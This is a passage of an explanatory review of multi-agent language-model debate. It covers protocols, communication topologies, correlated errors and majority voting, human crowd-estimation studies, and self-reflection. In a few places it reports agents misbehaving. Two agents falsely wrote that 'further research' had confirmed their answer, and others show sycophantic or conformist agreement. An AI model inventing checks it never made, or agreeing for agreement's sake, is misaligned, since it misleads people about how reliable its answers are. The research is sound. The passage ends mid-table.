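# Conformity and Convergence in Multi-Agent Language-Model Deliberation

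## How several language models deliberate on one question

In multi-agent debate, several runs of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question separately, then each reads the others' responses and answers again. Each run is called an *agent* and has its own prompt and context (the text available to it when it writes). An agent's *peers* are the other agents whose answers it can see. The name "debate" is slightly misleading, since most versions do not assign the agents opposing sides.

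Researchers have studied the method since 2023, mostly hoping to get more accurate answers. Agents that start out disagreeing usually end up agreeing, often on the right answer. Sometimes they agree on a wrong one, and an agent that had the right answer gives it up.

### The standard protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that later experiments mostly build on. The paper first circulated in 2023. The procedure runs like this:

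1. Every agent answers the question without seeing any other answer. These are the round 0 answers.
2. A script pastes the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's prompt.
3. Each agent answers again. For maths problems, the prompt offers the other solutions "as additional information" and repeats the question.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

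In one of the paper's worked examples, deliberation corrects an agent's wrong answer, as the designers intended. The agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 0, one agent calculated that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answered 595, which is correct. The other set up an equation it could not solve, tried some values and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it corrected the number of rubies but got the number of emeralds wrong and answered 560. It accepted 595 in the next round.

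*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalizes the protocol. Agent $i$ first gives an answer $y_{i,0}$ to question $x$. In round $t$ it receives $R_i^{(t)}$, the answers that it and its peers gave in round $t-1$, and produces $y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)})$, where $D$ stands for one round of debate. All agents update at the same time. After $T$ rounds, a voting function $V$ returns the most common of the answers $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}$. When $T = 0$, the protocol reduces to *independent voting*, which returns the most common initial answer. This is the obvious baseline for debate because it also pools several answers, but without showing agents each other's answers.

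Du and colleagues made that comparison and two others. They used three GPT-3.5 agents and one exchange (they count round 0 as the first of "two rounds"), with a hundred questions per task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Arithmetic | GSM8K (school maths problems) | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
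| One agent that rechecks its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Vote over six independent answers | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

The third row is the most important comparison because three agents answering twice also produce six answers, though the match is rough because debating agents must also read their peers' text. Debate scored four to seven points higher in every column, but each figure has a stated uncertainty of two to five points, so no single column is strong evidence. Two further results are more convincing. Debate also beat voting on three separate samples of GSM8K, and ten agents with one exchange beat a vote of fifty by four points on each of the three tasks. These results come from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and Choi and colleagues later found, with other models, that voting accounts for most of debate's gain over a single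 agent.

Du and colleagues also report that the agents in this founding experiment usually ended in agreement, with consensus rates of about 89% on the three tasks. Changing a few words in the prompt could change the rate. After three rounds on GSM8K, a prompt that began "Based off the opinion of other agents" led to 96.1% consensus. A prompt that presented those opinions as "additional advice" led to less consensus, 92.3%, but more accurate final answers.

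### Who reads whom

In the original protocol, every agent reads every other agent's responses, so the amount of input text grows quickly with the size of the team. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, removed some of the links between agents. They measured density as the number of links $E$ divided by the number possible among $N$ agents, $D = 2E / (N(N-1))$. Six agents in a ring, each reading only its two neighbours, have 6 of 15 possible links, so $D = 2/5$. With GPT-3.5 on a hundred algebra problems, the ring scored 66.0%, compared with 64.0% for the fully connected team, and used 41.5% less input text. On GSM8K, both scored 84.5%.

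Reading less did no harm, which is a little surprising. Li and colleagues offer two reasons. First, agents rarely change their answers once they all agree, which effectively ends the debate, and agents in a ring take longer to agree. Second, most of the agents' answers to hard questions are wrong, so reading more of them leads an agent further from the correct answer. They tested the second explanation on only three questions, which is enough to illustrate it but not to establish it.

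*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse debate in teams of eight agents, where each agent read two peers, either fixed or newly drawn each round. Neither arrangement was reliably more accurate. The paper also compared debates of two exchanges with debates of thirteen. With GPT-5.6 Luna on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the short debates scored 58.7% and the long ones 54.7%, and the short debates used less than a quarter as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). With GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the long debates did better, scoring 96.0% against 91.3%. Most differences between short and long debates were small, which suggests that any effect of exchange on the answers comes early.

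Another variant puts one agent in the middle. The others send it their answers, and it merges them into the answer for the next round. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, over two rounds. The centralised team averaged 65.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the fully connected team and 73.3% for the sparse one, presumably because a mistake by the merging agent reaches everybody at once. A central agent can help if it is better than the rest. Li and colleagues placed one GPT-3.5 agent among five copies of the smaller Mistral 7B to judge which of two chatbot replies people had rated less harmful. The team scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge, compared with 64.0% for a vote.

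A team can also hand the decision to a judge. In one early design, by Liang and colleagues (2023), one model gives an answer, a second argues against it, and a moderator runs the discussion until the two converge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for a different purpose, with AI systems arguing opposite sides so that a human could judge answers too hard to work out alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. Debaters need not agree in debate for oversight, so premature agreement is mainly a concern in debate for answer generation.

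*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists three common ways to turn a discussion into one answer: a majority vote, a judge, or consensus, where the discussion continues until no agent objects.

### What the agents exchange, and who they are

Agents can show each other everything they wrote (full-reasoning exchange) or only the option they chose (stance-only exchange). Stance-only exchange lets agents see how many chose each option but gives them no reasoning to check. Written reasoning can reveal a mistake, though it can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

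The evidence is mixed on how much agents gain from seeing each other's reasoning as well as their answers. Du and colleagues found that agents that saw only final answers scored 63.0% on MMLU, against 71.1% for agents that also saw the reasoning. A plain vote scored 67.0%, and one agent alone scored about the same as the agents that saw only answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found a much smaller gain from sharing reasoning. They tested five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The agents had one exchange on each question where they disagreed. On those questions, the average agent was right 44.5% of the time after the agents shared only their answers and 45.9% after they also shared their reasoning. The accuracy of the majority vote over all 4,900 questions rose only from 77.2% to 77.4%, while the text per question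 rose by more than half. The second experiment is far larger, so its estimate deserves more weight, at least for models of that strength.

Teams can also be *homogeneous*, made up of copies of one model, or *heterogeneous*, made up of different models. Copies do not always give the same answer, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Hao and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum, and their five copies still disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions. On the other 79%, the agents agreed before reading one another's answers. Some teams fall in between, with one model playing several characters. When Du and colleagues told their agents to behave like a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They also had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on twenty maths problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and together they solved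 17. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### One question, five agents

Suppose five agents face a question with four options, A to D. In round 0, agents 1, 2 and 3 answer B, and agents 4 and 5 answer C. Each agent then reads the other four agents' answers. In round 1, all five answer B.

When a model changes its answer during deliberation, a change from a wrong answer to the right one is a *correction*, and a change from the right answer to a wrong one is a *corruption*. A model can also change from one wrong answer to another.

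| Right answer | What agents 4 and 5 did | Agents right in round 0 | Agents right in round 1 | Vote before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Correction | 3 | 5 | Right both times |
| C | Corruption | 2 | 0 | Wrong both times |
| A or D | Switch from one wrong answer to another | 0 | 0 | Wrong both times |

Someone who sees only the final 5 to 0 vote cannot tell these rows apart. The majority chose B in every row, both before and after the exchange, so the exchange made the group look surer without changing its answer. The group's answer could have changed only if at least one of the first three agents had moved to C, and that could as easily have made a right answer wrong as corrected a wrong one.

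Agents that deliberate can also reach an answer that none of them gave at first. In an example from Du and colleagues, three agents calculating 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 first answered 236, −214 and 210. All three later gave the correct answer, 160, which a vote over their first answers could not have produced.

Corrections, corruptions and switches between wrong answers are all common. Hao and colleagues isolated 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when simply asked to reconsider, but switched to a peer's answer when shown what its peers had chosen. In 349 of these cases (36%) the agent went from wrong to right, in 295 it went from right to wrong, and in 316 it went from one wrong answer to another.

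### Agreement as evidence

People read agreement between models as a sign that the answer is sound, and companies now build products around that habit. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature called Council, which gives the same research task to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Each writes a full report, and a third model summarises where the two agree and where they diverge. Microsoft tells users that they can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Because the two models work separately, neither can persuade the other, though both may still have picked up the same error. Models lose that protection when they revise their answers after reading each other's. The problem is worse for plans, because a plan often has no answer key and agreement may be the user's only evidence that it is sound.

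Five agents guessing independently and at random among four options would all choose the same one about once in 256 tries. Unanimity in round 0 is therefore evidence that the agents either know the answer or share a mistake. The unanimity in round 1 of the example may mean much less. If agents 4 and 5 switched only because three others had said B, the 5 to 0 result holds no more information than the 3 to 2 split before it. It holds more if they read an argument for B, checked it and found their own error.

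The agents' messages are a poor guide to which of these happened. Du and colleagues asked two agents where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born. One answered Spain and the other Cuba. After the exchange, both gave the correct answer, Cuba, and wrote that "further research" had confirmed it, although neither could look anything up. Statements of agreement are no more reliable. Qian had teams of recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8, discuss opinion questions. When told to seek common ground, the agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to test the other side's position. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, agents chose the same option at the end as at the start.

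For that reason, it is safer to count answers than expressions of agreement. *Convergence* is a rise over the rounds in the share of agents that give the same answer, whatever the cause. Agents may converge because one of them gave a good reason, or because they shared an error from the start. An agent may adopt an answer because its peers gave it (conformity), or agree for the sake of agreeing (sycophancy). Later agents may follow earlier ones and ignore what they know themselves (an information cascade). A single model, once confident, may stop producing new ideas (degeneration of thought), and a group may never bring up the facts that only one member holds (a hidden profile).

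## Independent answers, shared errors and majority voting

A vote over round 0 answers can be more accurate than the agents that cast it. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out why for juries in 1785. Suppose five people choose between two options, each is right with probability 0.6, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

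$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

If five voters answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such voters, accuracy rises to about 85%, and with 101 it reaches about 98%. When voters are worse than chance, majority voting lowers accuracy. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

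With more than two options, the right answer doesn't need to be more likely than not. It only has to be the single answer each agent is most likely to give. Suppose an agent picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. A vote of five such agents, with ties broken at random, is right about 51% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the team grows. Choi and colleagues prove a general version for $N$ agents with identical beliefs that answer a question with $K$ options separately. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, then

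$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K} - 1\right)^2}$$

In the example, $K = 4$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, so the theorem applies only above 100 agents and guarantees 99% accuracy at about 1,000. This bound is far too loose to describe a team of five (Choi and colleagues give a separate result for small teams), but it shows that even a small lead makes the vote reliable if there are enough voters. The theorem assumes that the right answer has the lead. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, polling more copies of it makes that answer more likely to win.

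### Three meanings of independence

People call agents "independent" for at least three reasons: they do not communicate, their errors are statistically independent, or different companies trained them on different data. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes statistical independence, meaning that one agent's being wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

Neither answering separately nor using different models guarantees independent errors. Five copies of one model may never see each other's answers and still share all its misconceptions. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and gone through similar training afterwards.

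The usual way to express the cost of shared errors is an effective number of voters. Suppose $n$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between any two voters' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the voters always err together). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes, which measures how much that share swings from question to question:

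$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

For independent voters the variance is just $p(1-p)/n$. The effective number is the number of independent voters whose votes would swing equally widely:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five voters with $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent voters. Adding more voters never raises this effective number above $1/r$, which is 2 here.

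The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated, or at least that the average pair can represent the rest. More seriously, it matches only the variance, so it can't be used to predict how often the vote will be right. Two made-up cases show how much the vote's accuracy can differ when the variance is the same. In both, each voter is right 60% of the time and $r = 1/6$, so even an unlimited number of voters counts as only six independent voters.

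- On one question in six, the voters are all right together or all wrong together. On the rest they err independently. This is the model that Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use for shared failures. A very large vote is right about 93% of the time.
- Four questions in five are easy, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.7. The fifth is a trap, where that probability is 0.2. A very large vote is right 80% of the time, because it gets every easy question right and every trap wrong.

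*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an approximation that puts the effective number into a bell curve, which would give about 69% for both cases. A rule in *Odds Law* (2026) is a better guide. Under that rule, a very large vote fails exactly as often as shared circumstances push each voter below even odds. Shared errors that leave every voter above even odds only increase the number of voters needed to reach a given accuracy, while traps, which push voters below even odds, limit the vote's accuracy however many voters are added.

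### Shared errors before any exchange

Models that have never seen each other's answers make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

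Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The comparison with random picking overstates how unusual this agreement is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people taking an exam independently would cluster on them too. The cause hardly matters for a majority vote, since models that share an error vote for the same wrong answer either way.

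Accurate models also agree a lot merely because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity score that removes this effect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected for two independent models with their accuracies that spread errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

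Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the pattern has persisted. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The small models in the table are open models with at most nine billion parameters, and the three leading models are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
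|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models, three companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models (those three and three Geminis) | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Three of the best models available, from three competing companies, are equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. Their majority vote is still the most accurate in the table, because a few good judges can outperform many poor ones even when their errors are correlated. But it is only about a point more accurate than one of them alone. On a second benchmark, about the safety of responses, the same three averaged 71% individually, while their vote scored 68%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would mark accurate judges wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that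 randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their small judges, but wrong labels affect the correlation more when judges are accurate, because they make few real errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to measure how much of this is due to shared difficulty. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and labelled whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label served as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. To account for difficulty, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the models, varying those rates with how much the people had disagreed on each pair. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel and 71.8%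 for the best single model.

Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard, so Kohli's simulation probably understates the role of difficulty. The result on unanimous verdicts doesn't depend on the simulation. All nine models gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. A unanimous verdict from nine independent judges as accurate as these models would almost never be wrong. No model had read another's answer, so neither persuasion nor conformity could have produced the agreement.

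The same thing happens in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model was right. This share, the *recoverable headroom*, is what a better procedure could gain in principle. A large headroom doesn't show that the gain is achievable, since fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, with no way to tell which guess to trust.

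Comparing the vote with the best member is also a harsh test, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. Kohli's nine models averaged about 67.5%, so their vote beat a randomly picked model by four or five points on average.

### When people see each other's estimates

A team that starts with shared errors has less variety than its size suggests, and exchange can reduce it further. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people estimate numbers. For numbers, the benefit of a crowd comes from errors in opposite directions that cancel out, and a simple identity describes it:

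$$\text{squared error of the average} = \text{average squared error} - \text{variance of the estimates}$$

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 130. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Their mean guess is 110, which has a squared error of 100, and the variance of the guesses is 400. If the two then talk and both settle on 110, their average squared error falls from 500 to 100. The group's mean answer is still 110, but an outsider can no longer see the disagreement that would have been a reason to doubt it.

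Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found something close to this. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders police had recorded in 2006. Each student estimated each number five times and was paid for accuracy each time. Between estimates, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the condition.

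Students' estimates converged when they saw the estimates of others, but hardly at all when they did not. Although the students who saw others' estimates grew more confident, the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the estimates and closer to the edge, so their range became a worse guide to it.

Not everyone accepted this result, which *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) called surprising given earlier evidence that feedback improved estimates. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) then reported a larger online experiment with networks of 40 people. In the decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four neighbours. In the centralised networks, 39 people saw only the estimate of one central person, who saw the average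 of theirs. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations over two revisions, and the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62. In the control group, the error went from 0.69 to 0.68. Becker and colleagues explain the gain with a rule for how a person revises:

$$\text{new estimate} = \alpha \times \text{own estimate} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{neighbours' average}$$

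If the weight $\alpha$ that people put on their own estimate is unrelated to their accuracy, the average estimate in a decentralised network does not change. In the experiment, people with better first estimates revised them less, so the average moved towards their estimates. In the centralised networks, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side.

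In Lorenz and colleagues' groups, everyone saw the same information and nobody had a special position. The groups were therefore decentralised by Becker and colleagues' own definition, so centralisation does not explain their results. The two studies' designs differ in other ways.

| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues (decentralised) |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 12 | 40 |
| What each person saw | Average of all twelve, or every estimate | Average of four neighbours |
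| Estimates per question | 5 | 3 |
| Questions | Swiss geography and crime figures | Quantities in pictures, such as calories, coins or the share of people in hats |
| Measure of the group's answer | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean, and also the median |

The last row matters because a few students guessed enormous numbers. For the murder question, where the truth was 198, the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838, but the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of huge guesses) was 174. Students in the condition with averages saw the arithmetic mean, which pulled their estimates upwards. Because the geometric mean started slightly too low, this moved the group closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that the group's error fell slightly, and they attribute the fall to this effect.

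The two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found a large loss of variety and at most a small gain in accuracy. They differ on whether that gain is real and general. Whether influence improves accuracy probably depends on the group's first estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued from a simulation that it depends on the group's starting diversity and accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found support for a similar view. When a few first guesses were wildly high, groups did better if influence was concentrated in a few people, because a plain average gives those guesses their full weight. Without such guesses, equal influence worked better.

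These results carry over only partly to language models answering multiple-choice questions, because an agent cannot move a third of the way from B to C, and a wrong B does not cancel a wrong D. The mechanism that Becker and colleagues describe could carry over, in which case exchange would help if agents with the right answer held on to it more firmly than agents with a wrong one. Choi and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of debate, that without some such advantage for the right answer, exchange does not change an agent's expected belief in it.

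## Degeneration of thought and the loss of alternatives

An agent's firmness in holding to its answer helps the group when the answer is right but prevents correction when it is wrong. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, called one form of this *degeneration of thought*. It occurs in self-reflection, where a model criticises its own answer and then answers again without outside help. By their definition, once an agent "has established confidence in its answers", it can no longer "generate novel thoughts later through self-reflection", even if its first answer was wrong.

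Liang and colleagues measured this in two ways. First, they had some agents reflect alone and others debate in pairs, both for five rounds, and judged by hand whether each answer contradicted the one before it. Agents that reflected alone rarely contradicted themselves. Second, the researchers scored how much two translations of a sentence differed in wording, where 0 means identical. An agent's first translation and its revision after reflection scored 19.3, while the translations of two opposing debaters scored 49.7.

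Neither comparison is quite fair to self-reflection, because one debater was instructed to disagree. It would have contradicted its opponent even if the debate gave it no new ideas. The low scores still show that reflection changed little.

### Debate with assigned sides

Liang and colleagues' remedy gives each agent a role, unlike the standard protocol:

1. The affirmative side answers the question and gives its reasons.
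2. The negative side, under instructions to disagree, gives its own answer and reasons.
3. A judge reads the discussion. If it thinks the right answer has come up, it names that answer and the debate stops.
4. Otherwise the two sides speak again. After three rounds at most, the judge has to pick an answer from what they have written.

"Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate" tested debate mainly with GPT-3.5, partly on 200 puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s. Her average speed is 1.5 m/s, not the tempting 2 m/s, because she spends longer on the climb. GPT-3.5 alone solved 26.0% of the puzzles. It solved 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a vote over several answers and 37.0% with debate, while GPT-4 alone solved 51.0%. On 200 Chinese sentences containing an ambiguous word, professional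 translators rated the English translations produced by debate 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for self-reflection and 3.41 for GPT-4 alone.

Those models are long out of date, and the tasks suited the method, since telling an agent to object is likely to help when the first answer is usually wrong. On ordinary school maths problems the gain was smaller, from 70.2% to 73.8%.

The amount of disagreement also mattered. Liang and colleagues tried four instructions, ranging from agreeing on every point to disagreeing on every point. Good translations required some disagreement, but the most extreme instruction, which produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, was not the best. The default instruction told debaters only that they need not fully agree. Liang and colleagues suspect that debaters who must always disagree end up trying to win, though they did not test this. Smit and colleagues later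 found that more agreement worked better on medical questions. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, when the judge could not end the debate early, translations were best after the first round.

Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge may favour its own model. In debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's translation 136 times to 52 when GPT-4 took the negative side, and 120 to 77 when it took the affirmative. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, so an impartial judge would have preferred it too. Liang and colleagues report no mixed debates judged by GPT-3.5, which could have separated the two explanations.

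### What reflection does to answers

Self-reflection can lower a model's accuracy, which degeneration of thought alone does not explain, because a model that kept its first answers would keep the same score. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that were asked to review their answers and try again, twice. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5's fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on the same benchmark, but it fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

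Huang and colleagues also explained some of the gains that others had reported. Some experiments had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never revised a right answer. In another experiment, the review prompt contained a better explanation of the task than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put that explanation in the first prompt, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

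Newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted corrections and corruptions separately. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and corrupts a share $h$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K had $a = 0.174$, $r = 0.350$ and $h = 0.191$, so it gained 25.5 points even though it changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. The starting score is very low for this model, so part of the gain may come from the second prompt making up for a poor first one. With the same $r$ and $h$, any model that started above $r/(r+h)$, or about 65%, would have lost accuracy. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

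Revision seems to work best when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% on logic puzzles where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But in Codenames, a word game, the model changed its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer only with the first, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

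Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, separated the effect of revising an answer from the effect of having a second try. Their five models either revised an earlier answer or answered again without seeing it. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, revising was no better than answering again for four models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models estimated film ratings from written reviews, revising was worse for all five.

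Tao and colleagues then told the models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. A random guess among the other three options would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right option 41% of the time, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B did so only 17% of the time. This comes close to degeneration of thought in the literal sense, since those two models did worse than guessing even after being told their first answers were wrong. However, the questions a model gets wrong are also the ones on which it is most inclined to choose wrong options.

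The most direct measurement of models clinging to their earlier answers comes from programming. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), Verma gave small models up to eight more attempts at each program that failed its tests. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of new attempts were nearly identical to the one before, compared with 2% to 14% without it. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, eventually solved 68.8% of tasks when it saw its failed programs and 74.9% when it did not. The difference was not significant at seven billion parameters. Verma attributes this to the larger model's better first attempts, which made staying close to them less harmful.

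Models that write out long reasoning before answering also tend to keep their first answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight of them on maths problems. After an answer first appeared in the reasoning, more than 90% of the later reflections kept it, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. Many of these first answers were already right, so keeping them was not a failure. However, when Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they found that a range of open models could correct them within the same response.

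### Clinging and yielding

Degeneration of thought, in which an agent keeps its own answer, is easy to confuse with conformity, in which it gives its answer up, because both leave the group with fewer alternatives.

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a Chinese sentence literally says "eat up an enemy division" but means to destroy one. GPT-3.5 translated it literally and kept that version after self-reflection. In the debate, the affirmative side also translated it literally, and the negative side proposed "eliminate an enemy division". The judge had no preference at first. The affirmative side then argued that "eliminate" lost the sense of devouring, but the judge chose "eliminate".

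The affirmative agent never changed its position, so the debate did not correct its tendency to stick to its answer. The translation improved because another agent supplied an alternative and a third chose between them.

Now suppose three agents translate the sentence under the standard protocol, and all of them end with "eat up". This could have happened in several ways:

- All three began with "eat up" and kept it. They shared an error, and reading one another gave them nothing new to consider.
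- One began with "eliminate", saw that the other two had written "eat up", and switched because they had. This is conformity.
- One began with "eliminate" and would have switched on a second look anyway. Only a self-reflection control, in which the agent reconsiders without seeing its peers, can separate this from conformity.

Agents that cling to their answers need a push to consider others, but those that yield too easily need protection from such pushes, so a stronger instruction to reconsider can make things worse. When Zhang tested five review prompts on yes-or-no questions, the more forceful ones corrupted more answers than they corrected, and the neutral one did the least harm.

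The first case also shows how debate can move degeneration of thought from a single agent to the group. Once all the agents agree, each reads only restatements of its own answer, which is much like reflecting alone. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' observation that agents rarely change their answers after reaching agreement. An agent instructed to object can keep an alternative under discussion for longer, but only if it can think of a good one.

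### Variety when there is no right answer

The loss of alternatives matters more for plans, stories and research ideas, where a user may want several good options. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate reduces the variety of such outputs. The tasks were proposing research ideas from a keyword, writing argumentative essays, solving practical problems with a few household objects, and general creative writing. Five copies of one model answered, exchanged responses twice and passed their final versions to a judge, which chose one. The researchers ran this procedure 15 times per prompt and measured how much the chosen outputs differed in groups of five.

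Their main measure, the Vendi score, is an effective number of distinct outputs. A separate model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarities between the five outputs form a matrix, and if $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_5$ are its eigenvalues after division by five, then

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Five identical outputs score 1 and five unrelated ones score 5. If the outputs formed two unrelated groups, one of three identical outputs and one of two, the score would be about 1.96. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B, with an AI judge's quality ratings out of 100 in brackets.

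| Task | Best of five independent answers | Standard debate | Debate with both changes |
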